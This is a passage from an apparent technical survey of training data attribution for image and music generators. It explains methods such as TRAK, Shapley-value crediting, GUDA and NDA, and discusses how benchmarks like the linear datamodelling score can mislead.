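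The first test was the linear datamodelling score (LDS). It used 100 random halves of each training set, with five models trained on each half, and was computed at every hundredth step. On CIFAR-10, pixel similarity predicted the loss about as well as TRAK did in the noisiest steps. Only TRAK had predictive power throughout generation on both datasets.

The LDS still depends on f_t, so they next measured the possible images directly. For each of 50 generated images, they took the array at step 400, removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 training images with the highest scores at that step, and retrained. They then finished the image 5,000 times with the original model and 5,000 times using the retrained model only for steps 400 to 300. The scores apply to one step, so using the retrained model for the whole process would have mixed in effects from other steps, but using it for a single step might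 have had too small an effect to measure.

They compared the two sets of 5,000 images by their Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network trained to recognise objects turns each image into a list of features, and the FID measures how far apart the two sets are in the averages and covariances of those features. For all three removal sizes, removing the images that TRAK ranked highest raised the FID more than removing the most similar images did. This is evidence about a distribution, and it doesn't depend on the choice of f_t. But like DAS, the FID is a distance, so it doesn't show whether a set changed by having fewer horses or browner ones.

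The last test was again on single images. Georgiev and colleagues removed the training images with the highest scores at step 300, retrained the model, and generated 60 images again from the same seeds to see whether the model had "forgotten" them. Removing the images TRAK ranked highest had a large effect here too, although the scores came from one step and the retrained model ran every step. Georgiev and colleagues left attribution of the whole process to future work.

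### Quality scores for adversarial networks

A GAN produces images without any formula for their probability, so neither the log-probability nor the ELBO is available. As described earlier, Terashita and colleagues replaced the GAN's loss with a quality score V for a set of images. The effect of removing training image x_j is

ΔV = V(images generated without x_j) − V(images generated by the original model).

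Both generators start from the same set of random inputs. When a higher score is better, a positive ΔV indicates that x_j is harmful.

One of their scores, the inception score, uses a classifier that returns a probability p(y|x) for each class y:

V = exp(average of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))),

where p(y) is the average of those probabilities over all the images. Suppose there are ten classes. If the classifier recognises every image with certainty and each class appears equally often, the score is 10, the maximum. If every image is a seven, p(y|x) equals p(y) and the score is 1. But a generator that can draw only one picture of each digit also scores 10, because V doesn't register variety within a class.

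Estimating ΔV without retraining takes an extra step in a GAN because only the discriminator takes the training images as input. Removing x_j from a training step changes the discriminator's parameters. At the next step, the changed discriminator gives the generator a different gradient, which changes the generator's parameters and in turn affects the discriminator. Terashita and colleagues use a linear approximation to follow both changes through the rest of training. They then multiply the final change in the generator's parameters by the gradient of V, which they can compute because the classifier is a neural network.

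This method requires the parameters from every training step. In *Data Cleansing for GANs*, Terashita, Ohashi and Hara (2025) add a version that uses only the final parameters, which takes less memory. It assumes that training has settled near an equilibrium, where no small change to either network would improve that network. GAN training doesn't always reach one, so they also tested the method where the assumption might fail.

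The choice of score can change which images count as harmful. Terashita and colleagues also used influence on the FID, which compares generated images with real ones, to look for harmful handwritten digits. A training image that could be a four or a nine may lead the generator to draw ambiguous digits, which lowers the inception score. But if real handwriting contains many such digits, drawing some of them could improve the FID.

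### Dividing credit with Shapley values

A developer who wants to pay the artists or companies that supplied training data needs to know how much each of them contributed to the quality of the model. Leave-one-out can miss contributors who supply similar material, as with the two lighthouse photographs. The Shapley value of contributor i is

φ_i = (1/n) Σ_T [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)] / C(n−1, |T|).

Here T runs over every subset of the other contributors, v(T) is the quality of a model trained on their data, n is the number of contributors, and C(n−1, |T|) is the number of subsets of the same size as T that leave out i. Equivalently, one can add the contributors one at a time, record how much each one changes v, and average over all possible orders.

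Suppose A and B sell photographs of the same harbour, and C sells a few portraits. The quality score is 0 with no data, 1 with C alone, 6 with A or B or both without C, and 9 with C and at least one of the others.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 0 | 1 |
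| C, B, A | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 3 |

C ranks first under leave-one-out but last under the Shapley value. The three Shapley values add up to 9, the quality of the full model, while the leave-one-out values add up to only 3. A developer could therefore use the Shapley values to divide a fixed sum of money.

The disadvantage is cost. Three contributors have eight subsets, but 258 contributors have more than 10⁷⁷, and each subset needs its own model.

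### Crediting artists, brands and hospitals

Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026), in *SurrogateSHAP*, estimate Shapley values for text-to-image models and similar generators without training a model for each subset. They tested their method on three datasets:

- CIFAR-20 has 20 classes of small photographs, and each class counts as a contributor. The properties are the inception score and the FID.
- A set of 5,000 Post-Impressionist paintings has 258 artists as contributors. The property is the average score from an automatic predictor of how attractive people find a picture.
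- A set of 4,468 fashion photographs has 100 brands as contributors. One of the properties is the diversity of the generated images.

Their main shortcut is to reuse the model trained on everyone's data. To imitate a model trained on only ten of the artists, they prompt it only for paintings by those ten. They do this for several hundred subsets, fit a set of decision trees that predicts the property from the list of contributors, and compute exact Shapley values for the trees. On CIFAR-20, evaluating a subset this way takes about 11 minutes, compared with almost four hours for retraining.

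The shortcut is reasonably accurate for the smaller models. Its typical error, as a share of the range of values, was 7% on CIFAR-20, 12% for the paintings and 27% for the fashion photographs. Even two real training runs on the same subset differed by 5%, 8% and 12% respectively.

The table shows the LDS when the subsets are random halves of the contributors. For the four gradient-based methods, Lu and colleagues averaged the scores over many generated images, then summed the averages for each contributor.

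| Method | Inception score | FID | Attractiveness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.24 | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| TRAK at one step (Georgiev and colleagues) | 0.11 | −0.34 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| D-TRAK | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.18 |
| DAS | 0.25 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| SurrogateSHAP | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

(The text of the paper gives 0.44 for SurrogateSHAP and −0.21 for D-TRAK on attractiveness, which leaves them in first and last place.)

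The gradient methods do badly partly because they estimate a training image's effect on a denoising loss or a noise prediction. An image can have a large effect on either without making the generated pictures more attractive.

SurrogateSHAP also benefits from how Lu and colleagues define the property. Whether they retrain or use the shortcut, they score each subset of artists using only prompts that name those artists, so removing an artist changes the test prompts as well as the training data. Suppose a model's paintings in the styles of three artists score 4, 6 and 8, an average of 6. Removing the first artist raises the average to 7, even if the model hasn't changed.

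The shortcut never changes the model, so all the influence it measures comes from the choice of prompts. Since the shortcut predicts the scores of retrained models fairly well, much of the influence measured by retraining probably comes from the choice of prompts too. Measuring influence this way makes sense for a company that would stop offering an artist's style once it removed the artist's work. But it doesn't credit an artist whose paintings helped the model draw better trees in other artists' styles.

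The rankings do identify contributors whose removal changes average attractiveness. It fell by 7.7% when Lu and colleagues retrained the model without the top 20% of artists, and rose by 3.6% when they retrained it without the bottom 20%.

They also used the method to find the source of a bias. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs of skin from ten hospitals and ran two classifiers on the generated images, one for the patient's sex and one for melanoma, a skin cancer. The property they attributed was the correlation between the two classifiers' outputs. It should have been close to zero but was 0.21, and the Shapley values attributed it mainly to one hospital. Many of that hospital's photographs contained dark hairs, which were more common in male patients and resembled the dark pigment of melanoma. Without that hospital's data, the correlation fell almost to zero.

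### What a metric supplies in place of a label

Like a label, a quality metric gives researchers a number to compare and a direction that counts as better, but it applies to a collection of outputs. If the average attractiveness of generated pictures falls when an artist's work is removed from the training data, the work was helping by that measure, and researchers can conclude this without a correct version of any picture. But the metric can't show whether a single picture is right or where it came from. A training image that improves the average may still have made that picture worse.

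The standard of quality also has to come from somewhere:

- The inception score depends on a classifier, and so on the people who chose its classes and labelled its training images.
- The FID depends on the reference images. If these include a contributor's own work, the generator loses marks for failing to imitate that work once it is gone, whether or not anyone wanted such pictures.
- An attractiveness predictor reproduces the taste of the people who rated its training pictures. Lu and colleagues found that the artists it ranked highest painted warm, atmospheric scenes. An artist whose work is meant to be harsh could receive less money for succeeding.

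The hospital case is more straightforward because there are medical reasons to want a correlation near zero, but the result still depends on two classifiers that can make mistakes. When researchers use a metric, they make the human judgement in designing it instead of judging each item. This makes the judgement easier to apply to thousands of images, but also easier to overlook.

### When training runs differ

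Averaging over many outputs removes most of the randomness in sampling, but training is also random, so two generators trained on the same data can differ in how often they draw horses. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec et al.) therefore compares the distribution of a property over training runs that include x_j with its distribution over runs that don't. The influence of x_j can be the difference in means, the difference in variances or the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

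The mean across training runs can stay the same while the spread changes. Suppose 20% of a generator's images contain a watermark in every run. Without one document explaining watermarks, half the runs produce watermarks on 40% of their images and the other half on none. The average is still 20%, so influence as usually measured is zero. The Wasserstein distance (in its squared-error form) is 20 percentage points, because the share of watermarked images changed by that much in every run. This matters to a developer who trains an expensive model only once.

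Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They predicted which training images could be removed to make an output vary less between runs while barely changing its average, and retraining confirmed the predictions. They also ranked random subsets of the training data by their effect on the mean and by their effect on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 11% of their subsets, and 8% for a network that predicts the strength of concrete, compared with the 10% expected from unrelated rankings. In these tests, knowing a subset's influence on the mean was almost no help in predicting its influence on the variance.

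They justify influence functions without the usual assumption that the loss has a unique minimum. Like MAGIC, they differentiate through every step of a training run. They prove that, as training continues with a shrinking learning rate, the response of the final parameters to the weight of x_j approaches the influence-function estimate at whichever minimum the run reaches. The two may still differ along directions in which the loss is flat. If the run ends at a saddle point, the response grows without limit.

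This gives influence functions a new interpretation. If we train many models on the full dataset and shift each one's parameters by H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_j)/N, the shifted models approximate the collection that retraining without x_j would produce, although individual shifted models need not match individual retrained ones. A second proof supports the same formula by assuming instead that training ends at parameters drawn from a Boltzmann distribution, which favors low losses. In the limit where that distribution concentrates on the lowest losses, no other small shift of the parameters matches the retrained collection better.

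The approximation was better for the mean than for the variance. Influence functions found the digits that affected the variance, but only differentiating through the whole of training did well at ranking many subsets by their effect on it.

The results also help explain why leave-one-out tests often make attribution methods look useless. On the concrete data, the predicted and actual effects of removing one example were almost uncorrelated when each came from a single run. Averaging over hundreds of runs raised the correlation to nearly 0.9. Removing one example had a real effect, but it was much smaller than the differences between runs. All these experiments used small networks that predict labels or numbers, and hundreds of training runs would be impractical for a large image generator.

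### Removing a whole class or style

The effect of removing a whole class or style is easier to see than the effect of removing one artist's works, which attribution decay can hide. In *GUDA*, Murata and colleagues measure a group's influence by how much lower a generated image's ELBO is under a model trained without the group.

Retraining once per group is feasible for ten classes but not for thousands of artists, so Murata and colleagues use unlearning instead. They add noise to an image from the group and find the ten closest images in the rest of the dataset. They then train the full model to denoise towards those images instead of the original, giving more weight to the ones more likely to have produced the noisy image. A second loss term keeps the model's predictions for the remaining data close to what they were. Before they simplify it, the unlearning objective is the same as that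 of ordinary training without the group. Unlearning takes 20 passes through the data, compared with 2,400 for retraining.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ten retrained models, each missing one class. When they trained the full model, they also left out one random class in each pass, so that all the models saw the same number of images. For 2,048 generated images, they checked how often each method identified the same most influential class as retraining did. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The table also shows the result when exact log-probability replaces the ELBO in the retrained models.

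| Method | Same top class (ELBO) | Same top class (log-probability) | Rank correlation over all classes (ELBO) | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 64.5% | 0.27 | 2 hours |
| DAS | 71.6% | 63.9% | 0.27 | 35 hours |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | 58.8% | 0.25 | under a minute |
| D-TRAK | 60.9% | 56.6% | 0.26 | 31 hours |
| TRAK | 11.8% | 11.2% | 0.03 | 31 hours |
| Retraining | – | – | – | 208 hours |

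GUDA leads DAS by about one percentage point, which could be chance, so its advantage here is speed. DAS did this well only with suitable settings. Stronger damping lowered its figure from 71.6% to 29.3%, and taking the highest score in each class instead of the average gave 62.5%.

The choice of f mattered about as much as the choice of method. With the same retrained models, the top class was the same under the ELBO and the log-probability for only 68% of the images. Numerical error in the log-probability causes some of this disagreement, but even perfect estimates of one quantity would often give the wrong top class for the other.

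The rank correlations are low for all the methods, so even the best ones identify the main class much better than they order the rest. This may partly be because Murata and colleagues retrained only once for each class. If several classes have small effects, chance differences between training runs could decide their order.

### Artistic styles

In a harder test, Murata and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 60 artistic styles and attributed 320 generated images to 16 of them. The prompts described visual features such as "impasto" without naming the style. GUDA picked the same most influential style as retraining for 45.6% of the images, compared with 33.8% for CLIP similarity. The unlearning method from Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues matched retraining for 4.7%, below the 6.3% expected from guessing, but they designed it to rank individual training images.

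Text prompts complicate the counterfactual because removing a style also removes the prompts that describe it, so the remaining data don't show how the model should respond to such a prompt. Murata and colleagues train the model to respond as if the prompt described one of the remaining styles, usually a similar one. Choosing the replacement style at random gave 44.7% agreement, and deleting the description of the style gave 40.0%.

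The retrained models also started from Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a vast number of images, probably including Cubist paintings. Leaving out the Cubism images removes only 400 fine-tuning images, so a low score for Cubism wouldn't show that Cubist paintings had no influence on a generated image.

### How the grouping changes the answer

An example's group can support or oppose a generated item, depending on which other examples are in the group. The earlier five-number generator has training data 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the generated item is 5.414. The training numbers can be grouped with their neighbours or with numbers at the same distance from the middle. The table shows the exact change in the item's log-density after each deletion.

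| Grouping | Group deleted | Change in log-density |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 0 and 2 | +0.61 |
| Neighbours | 4 | −0.09 |
| Neighbours | 6 and 8 | −1.51 |
| Equal distances | 0 and 8 | +0.30 |
| Equal distances | 2 and 6 | −0.11 |
| Equal distances | 4 | −0.09 |

With the same data, model, item and f, the group containing 8 is by far the strongest supporter of the item if 8 is grouped with 6, but it opposes the item if 8 is grouped with 0. This is because deleting both 0 and 8, the two extremes, makes the generator concentrate on values near 4.

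Murata and colleagues tested a milder version of the problem by moving a random 5% of the images in each CIFAR-10 class into other classes, then retraining with the altered groups and repeating the comparison. GUDA's agreement with retraining fell from 72.7% to 67.3%, and agreement for DAS and CLIP similarity fell by about as much. Because the retrained models used the altered groups too, this shows how well the methods work when some images are in the wrong group, but not how much the retraining results themselves changed.

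The test groups were also unusually convenient, because they didn't overlap and were equal in size within each dataset, with 5,000 images per CIFAR-10 class and 400 per style. In other datasets, one artist may have ten works and another ten thousand, so a ranking of artists by total influence may partly be a ranking by number of works. Dividing by the number of works would instead favour artists with a few distinctive pieces. A painting can also belong to an artist, a museum and a style at once. GUDA doesn't yet handle overlapping groups, so it can't be used to divide credit for a painting between the artist and the museum.

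## Checking an attribution when the true answer is unknown

Even after choosing an output function f, researchers don't know which training examples influenced a given output, because retraining without each example in turn takes far too much compute. Instead, they test attribution methods in ways that take less compute, and each test measures something slightly different.

### What a high LDS means

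The linear datamodelling score (LDS) compares a method's predictions with the results of real retraining. But it measures only how well the method predicts f, which someone has to choose first.

The five-number generator illustrates this, because every retraining is exact. There are ten ways to keep three of the numbers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. For each subset, we refit the model, compute the log-density it assigns to the original item, 5.414, and measure how far the item moves when the model regenerates it from the same noise. We then compare two attribution methods that make no estimation errors. One scores each number by how much deleting it alone lowers the log-density, and the other by how far deleting it alone moves the item. The table gives their LDS over the ten subsets.

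| Method | LDS when f is the log-density | LDS when f is the distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact drop in log-density | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Exact distance moved | −0.05 | 0.33 |

The ranking of the two methods reverses when f changes. A researcher who ran only the first benchmark would call the second method worthless, even though its scores are exact for a different f.

The low figure of 0.33 has another cause. LDS adds up the scores of the examples in each subset, but distances aren't additive, as with DAS. Here, deleting both 0 and 8 moves the item by only 0.60, less than deleting either one alone. In their 2025 survey, Deng and colleagues list this assumption of additivity among the limitations of LDS. A method can score lower on LDS because examples interact, even if each of its scores is right.

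The ranking of real methods also changes with the test used. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, compared D-TRAK with their own method, NDA, which matches small patches of images without using the trained model. They computed the LDS with the denoising loss as f. For each of 60 generated images, they also removed the 1,000 training images with the highest scores, retrained, and generated the image again from the same seed.

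| Measure | NDA, CIFAR-2 | D-TRAK, CIFAR-2 | NDA, CelebA | D-TRAK, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDS | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Median pixel distance after removal | 8.43 | 7.68 | 14.38 | 13.18 |
| CLIP similarity after removal | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

D-TRAK has the higher LDS, but removing the images selected by NDA changes the pixels more. By CLIP similarity, where a lower number means a bigger change, removing D-TRAK's images has the larger effect, though the gap of 0.01 could easily be chance. The last two rows come from the same retrained models and differ only in how two images are compared.

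LDS figures from different papers aren't comparable either. D-TRAK scored 0.19 on generated CIFAR-2 images here and 0.26 in Lin and colleagues' tests, although both groups used the denoising loss and 64 random halves of the training set.

### Random seeds and random halves

LDS benchmarks usually delete half the data because the effect of a single example tends to be too small to detect amid the variation between training runs. Suppose f varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, and deleting one example shifts its average by 0.01. The difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of √(2/n), so making the shift twice the standard error takes 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. Deng and colleagues cite work in which models trained with and without one example often remained indistinguishable even after averaging over several retrained models.

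Random halves give a much stronger signal. If the effects of N training examples are independent, additive and of typical size a, the standard deviation of f across random halves is about a√N/2. This is about 35a for 5,000 examples and 112a for 50,000, so a few runs per half are often enough to see the differences.

However, using random halves changes the counterfactual. In the earlier example, either of two nearly identical lighthouse photographs, A and B, is enough for the model to draw the lighthouse. The lighthouse always appears when a random half contains A. Without A, it appears only if the half contains B, which happens about half the time. The average effect of A across random halves, a kind of average game theorists call a Banzhaf value, is therefore 0.5, but its leave-one-out effect on the full dataset is zero. A method that gives both photographs high scores would do well on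 LDS and badly on a leave-one-out test. Someone who wants to know whether removing one photograph would have changed the existing model needs the leave-one-out answer, which LDS doesn't test.

### Repeating the same training run

Researchers can eliminate most of the noise by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. Deng and colleagues did this in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, leaving an example out of a single training step. They used the test to measure the accuracy of methods that follow an example's effect through training and to find where the estimates go wrong.

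In plain gradient descent, skipping x_j at step s shifts the parameters by η_s ∇ℓ(x_j, θ_s), where η_s is the learning rate (leaving aside the division by batch size). Each later step t multiplies this shift by I − η_t H_t, where H_t is the Hessian for that step's data. To first order, the final change in f is

η_s ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇ℓ(x_j, θ_s).

One source of error is that this formula doesn't match the optimiser. Developers of large models mostly use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares and uses them to rescale each parameter's step. Removing an example changes those averages and therefore later steps, an effect the formula leaves out. Including it produced the gains on language models described earlier.

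Most of the remaining error comes from treating each training step as linear. The error per step grows with the learning rate, and the errors accumulate until training ends. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the corrected method's rank correlation with the true effects was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001, 0.51 at 0.0001 and 0.09 at 0.001. In the last few steps, the method ranked the examples in each batch almost perfectly, even at the highest rate. Rounding and hardware differences contributed little to the error.

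Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error in each example's attribution score without retraining. On two small networks, the estimate's rank correlation with the size of the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89. Users could use an estimate like this to identify which scores to distrust.

This test comes closer than the others to a known true answer, but it covers only one use of an example in one run. An example that the model sees in ten passes therefore has ten separate effects. Deng and colleagues tested classifiers and language models and left diffusion models to future work.

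### Removing the top-ranked data

Many of the experiments described earlier tested a method by removing its K top-ranked examples together and comparing the effect with that of removing K random ones. A larger effect from the top-ranked set shows that its members matter jointly, but individual members may not matter at all. For example, the top 1,000 images might consist of the two lighthouse photographs and 998 pictures of fields. Removing them all would turn the lighthouse into an empty coast, so the method would pass, even though the pictures of fields did not contribute to the change.

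Exact scores can also fail this test. In the five-number generator, deleting 8 moves the regenerated item the most and deleting 0 moves it the second most, so with K = 2 the test removes both. This moves the item by 0.60, which is less than removing 8 alone and less than the average for a random pair, 1.02, so perfectly accurate scores would do worse than random choice. The pair with the largest effect is 6 and 8, at 2.60.

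The test also doesn't find the smallest set of training examples that matters. In the survey, Deng and colleagues describe a measure for classifiers based on the smallest set whose removal changes the predicted class. For a generator, researchers first have to decide what counts as a change, such as a different next token or an image beyond a certain distance from the original. They then typically use the attribution scores to guide the search. If removing the top 40 examples changes the output, the smallest set has at most 40 members, but it could have two. Checking every pair in a dataset of 5,000 images would require retraining the model about 12.5 million times.

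Comparing the effect on the chosen output with the effect on other outputs makes the test more informative. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* with four music generators they had fine-tuned on 30,000 ten-second clips. For each of 12 prompts, they fine-tuned the original model again without the 3,000 clips that scored highest specifically for that prompt's pieces. For all four generators and both attribution methods tested, the probability of those pieces fell more on average than that of similar pieces from other prompts. Removing clips that matter for all the model's music would have lowered both probabilities by a similar amount.

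### Planting the answer

Researchers can also create a case in which they know part of the answer. In 2023, Wang, Efros and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a chosen image or small set of images, called the exemplar, so they could be sure it had influenced the results. During fine-tuning they linked each exemplar to an invented word, which they then used in prompts to generate images of that object or in that style. Each fine-tuning run took about six minutes. They made 6,930 models from single photographs of objects and 11,362 from small sets of artworks in one style, then generated over four million images.

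They then mixed the exemplars with a million random images from LAION, the dataset used to train the original model, and measured the share of an image's exemplars that a method ranked in its top ten. Random guessing would find about one in 100,000. All the methods they tested measured similarity using neural networks that turn each image into a list of numbers. Without further training, these networks found 19% to 55% of the exemplars for objects and 17% to 23% for styles. Networks designed to detect copies or describe artistic style did worse than general-purpose ones. Training an extra layer on the planted examples improved the results, even for kinds of object that the layer hadn't seen in training.

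Attribution is easier after fine-tuning on one image than after ordinary training. The model sees the exemplar repeatedly at the end of training, and the invented word ties it to the test prompts. In ordinary training, an image is one of millions and may have many close substitutes. Wang and colleagues also discarded object categories for which the fine-tuned models failed to reproduce the exemplar faithfully. This gives cleaner data, but it selects cases in which the influential image also resembles the output, which favours similarity measures.

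The benchmark also counts every other image as a wrong answer. If the prompt asks for a tattoo of a particular building, pictures of tattoos in the original training data probably influenced the result too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this as noise in their labels. A method that can't find the exemplar has missed a strong influence, but finding it doesn't show that the method is right about the other images.

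They checked how far the results generalise by fine-tuning on larger sets of unrelated photographs. With sets of 1, 10 or 100 photographs, a method's score on the planted benchmark correlated with how well it found them, at 0.79 or higher. With 1,000 photographs, the correlation was only 0.10, and even the best method ranked less than 4% of them in its top thousand. Since 1,000 photographs is still a tiny training set, a method's benchmark score is weak evidence of how well it measures influence in ordinary training.

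### Resemblance as evidence

Searching for similar training images is an unreliable way to find the source of a generated picture, because resemblance is neither sufficient nor necessary for influence. A photograph that was never in the training set can look exactly like the output, and removing one of the two lighthouse photographs changes nothing. An example can also have influence without resembling the output. Of the five training numbers, 0 is the farthest from 5.414, yet deleting it moves the regenerated item more than deleting any other number except 8.

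Similarity can still be a useful clue. Han, Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on music in which similarity matched influence poorly on average but well for the most influential pieces. However, some training pieces that resembled the output had a negative influence on it.

Similarity also depends on which features are compared. *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) used the same similarity formula with three different audio networks to search for training tracks that resembled a piece of music. One network, MERT, ranked tracks mostly by a pattern that had a correlation of 0.90 with timbre (the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute) and 0.68 with harmony. For CLEWS, which was trained to recognise cover songs, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.23. The music and the training tracks were the same, so these differences come from the networks and are not evidence of what influenced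 the generator.

### Attribution without the trained model

NDA, the patch-matching method from Zhao and colleagues, is a more principled use of similarity. It starts from a known formula for a denoiser that fits a finite training set perfectly. Given a noisy image, such a denoiser computes a weighted average of the training images, where each weight is the probability that the noisy image came from that training image. It could only reproduce its training data. But if it handles each small patch separately and can draw on patches from anywhere in any training image, it can combine them into new pictures. Kamb and Ganguli worked out this version in 2024, and NDA uses its weights as influence scores. For a noisy patch x of the generated image, the weight of a training patch u is

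w(u) = exp(−‖x − a_t u‖² / 2b_t²) / Σ exp(−‖x − a_t v‖² / 2b_t²),

where the sum runs over all training patches v, and a_t and b_t are the mixing coefficients for noise level t. Suppose there are only two training patches, at squared distances of 1 and 3. If b_t² is 0.5, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If b_t² is 2, they are 0.62 and 0.38, so more noise spreads the credit more evenly.

For each position in the generated image, NDA adds up the weights of the 100 best-matching patches in a training image. It then sums over all positions, averages over five noise levels, and combines the result with the same calculation at half the resolution. The table shows the LDS on generated images.

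| Method | Uses the trained model? | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | No | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| TRAK | Yes | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| NDA | No | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| D-TRAK | Yes | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

NDA's LDS is at least about twice as high as that of TRAK, which has full access to the network, and isn't far below D-TRAK's. LDS compares predictions with averages over retrained models. Those averages depend on the data and the training procedure, so a method can predict them without inspecting any particular network. A good LDS is therefore weak evidence that a method reveals anything about the network in question.

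Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that NDA produces the same attributions for every model trained on the same data. If two developers trained generators on the same photographs, NDA would attribute a given picture to the same photographs for both generators, even if one had memorised far more than the other. A benchmark could test for this by retraining both generators and checking whether a method's scores differ between them in the same way as the retraining results.

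NDA depends indirectly on retrained models. Zhao and colleagues chose its patch sizes and other settings by the LDS these produced on held-out images. This took 192 retrained models per dataset, three for each of 64 subsets. Someone with only a picture and a training set couldn't repeat that tuning and would have to assume the published settings suit their data.

Zhao and colleagues suggest reading NDA more broadly, as a formal version of how people guess an image's sources without knowing how it was made. That is a reasonable goal, but it measures perceived similarity. People can agree on which picture looks like the source even if that picture didn't cause the image.

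### Warning signs in the scores

When retraining takes too much compute, researchers can still check the scores for warning signs. Han, Panahi and Tatar check whether a method ranks the training data almost the same way for every query. One of their measures is the average absolute correlation between the score lists for different queries. Another is the share of the scores' sum of squares that a single shared pattern explains. They compared these measures with the published LDS of four methods on a model that generates piano music.

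| Method | LDS | Correlation between queries | Share explained by one pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| TracIn | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Both checks put the methods in the same order as LDS. The paper says that its two other checks do so as well, but the values it reports for them give different orders. Four methods are also too few for a convincing test, since a random order would match that of LDS one time in 24. More importantly, a method that assigned independent random scores would get about 0.01 on both checks, better than TRAK. The checks can therefore reveal a faulty method, but they can't show that a method's scores are right.

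The checks revealed a failure at one stage of a larger audio generator, where the cosine similarity of gradients selected nearly the same training tracks for all 7,148 queries. These tracks were similar to one another in timbre, almost 30 standard deviations more so than random groups, so anyone judging the methods by how coherent their top results sounded would have ranked this one first.

### Influence shared by many outputs

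Rankings that barely change between queries can be correct, because some training data may affect everything a model generates. Han, Liu and colleagues therefore split each score into three parts. The global part is a training clip's average score over all generated pieces. The group part is the clip's average score over a cluster of pieces with similar scores, minus the global part. The specific part is the remainder. Suppose a clip scores 6, 4, 1 and 1 for four pieces, and the first two pieces form one cluster and the last two another. The global part is 3, the group part is +2 for the first two pieces and −2 for the last two, and the specific parts are +1, −1, 0 and 0.

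They applied this to 480 pieces from each of their four music generators. With a simple dot product of gradients, the global part accounted for 11% to 40% of the variation in scores, compared with 0.2% expected by chance. With TRAK, it accounted for 2% to 4%. In all four generators, removing the clips with the highest global scores lowered the average probability of the generated pieces more than removing random clips did, so at least some of the shared ranking reflects a real dependence on those clips.

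The group part also had an effect. Removing a cluster's top clips by TRAK score lowered the probability of that cluster's pieces more than any other cluster's in all 12 cases for the smaller MusicGen model and in 10 of 12 for the smaller InspireMusic model. Two pieces from the same cluster shared a genre 9% to 20% of the time, depending on the model and method, compared with 8% by chance. Han, Liu and colleagues don't know what the clusters represent. They conclude that the clusters are unrelated to genre, though the higher figures suggest a weak connection.

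If developers used unadjusted attribution scores to pay musicians, the owners of globally influential clips would receive part of the payment for nearly every piece. Han, Liu and colleagues suggest that the global part of a score is closer to a general fee for using music in training. If developers paid by the specific part instead, who got paid would depend partly on how the generated pieces were grouped. When the researchers grouped pieces by genre instead of by score, about half of the 50 clips with the highest specific scores changed for the dot product of gradients, and about 30% changed for TRAK.
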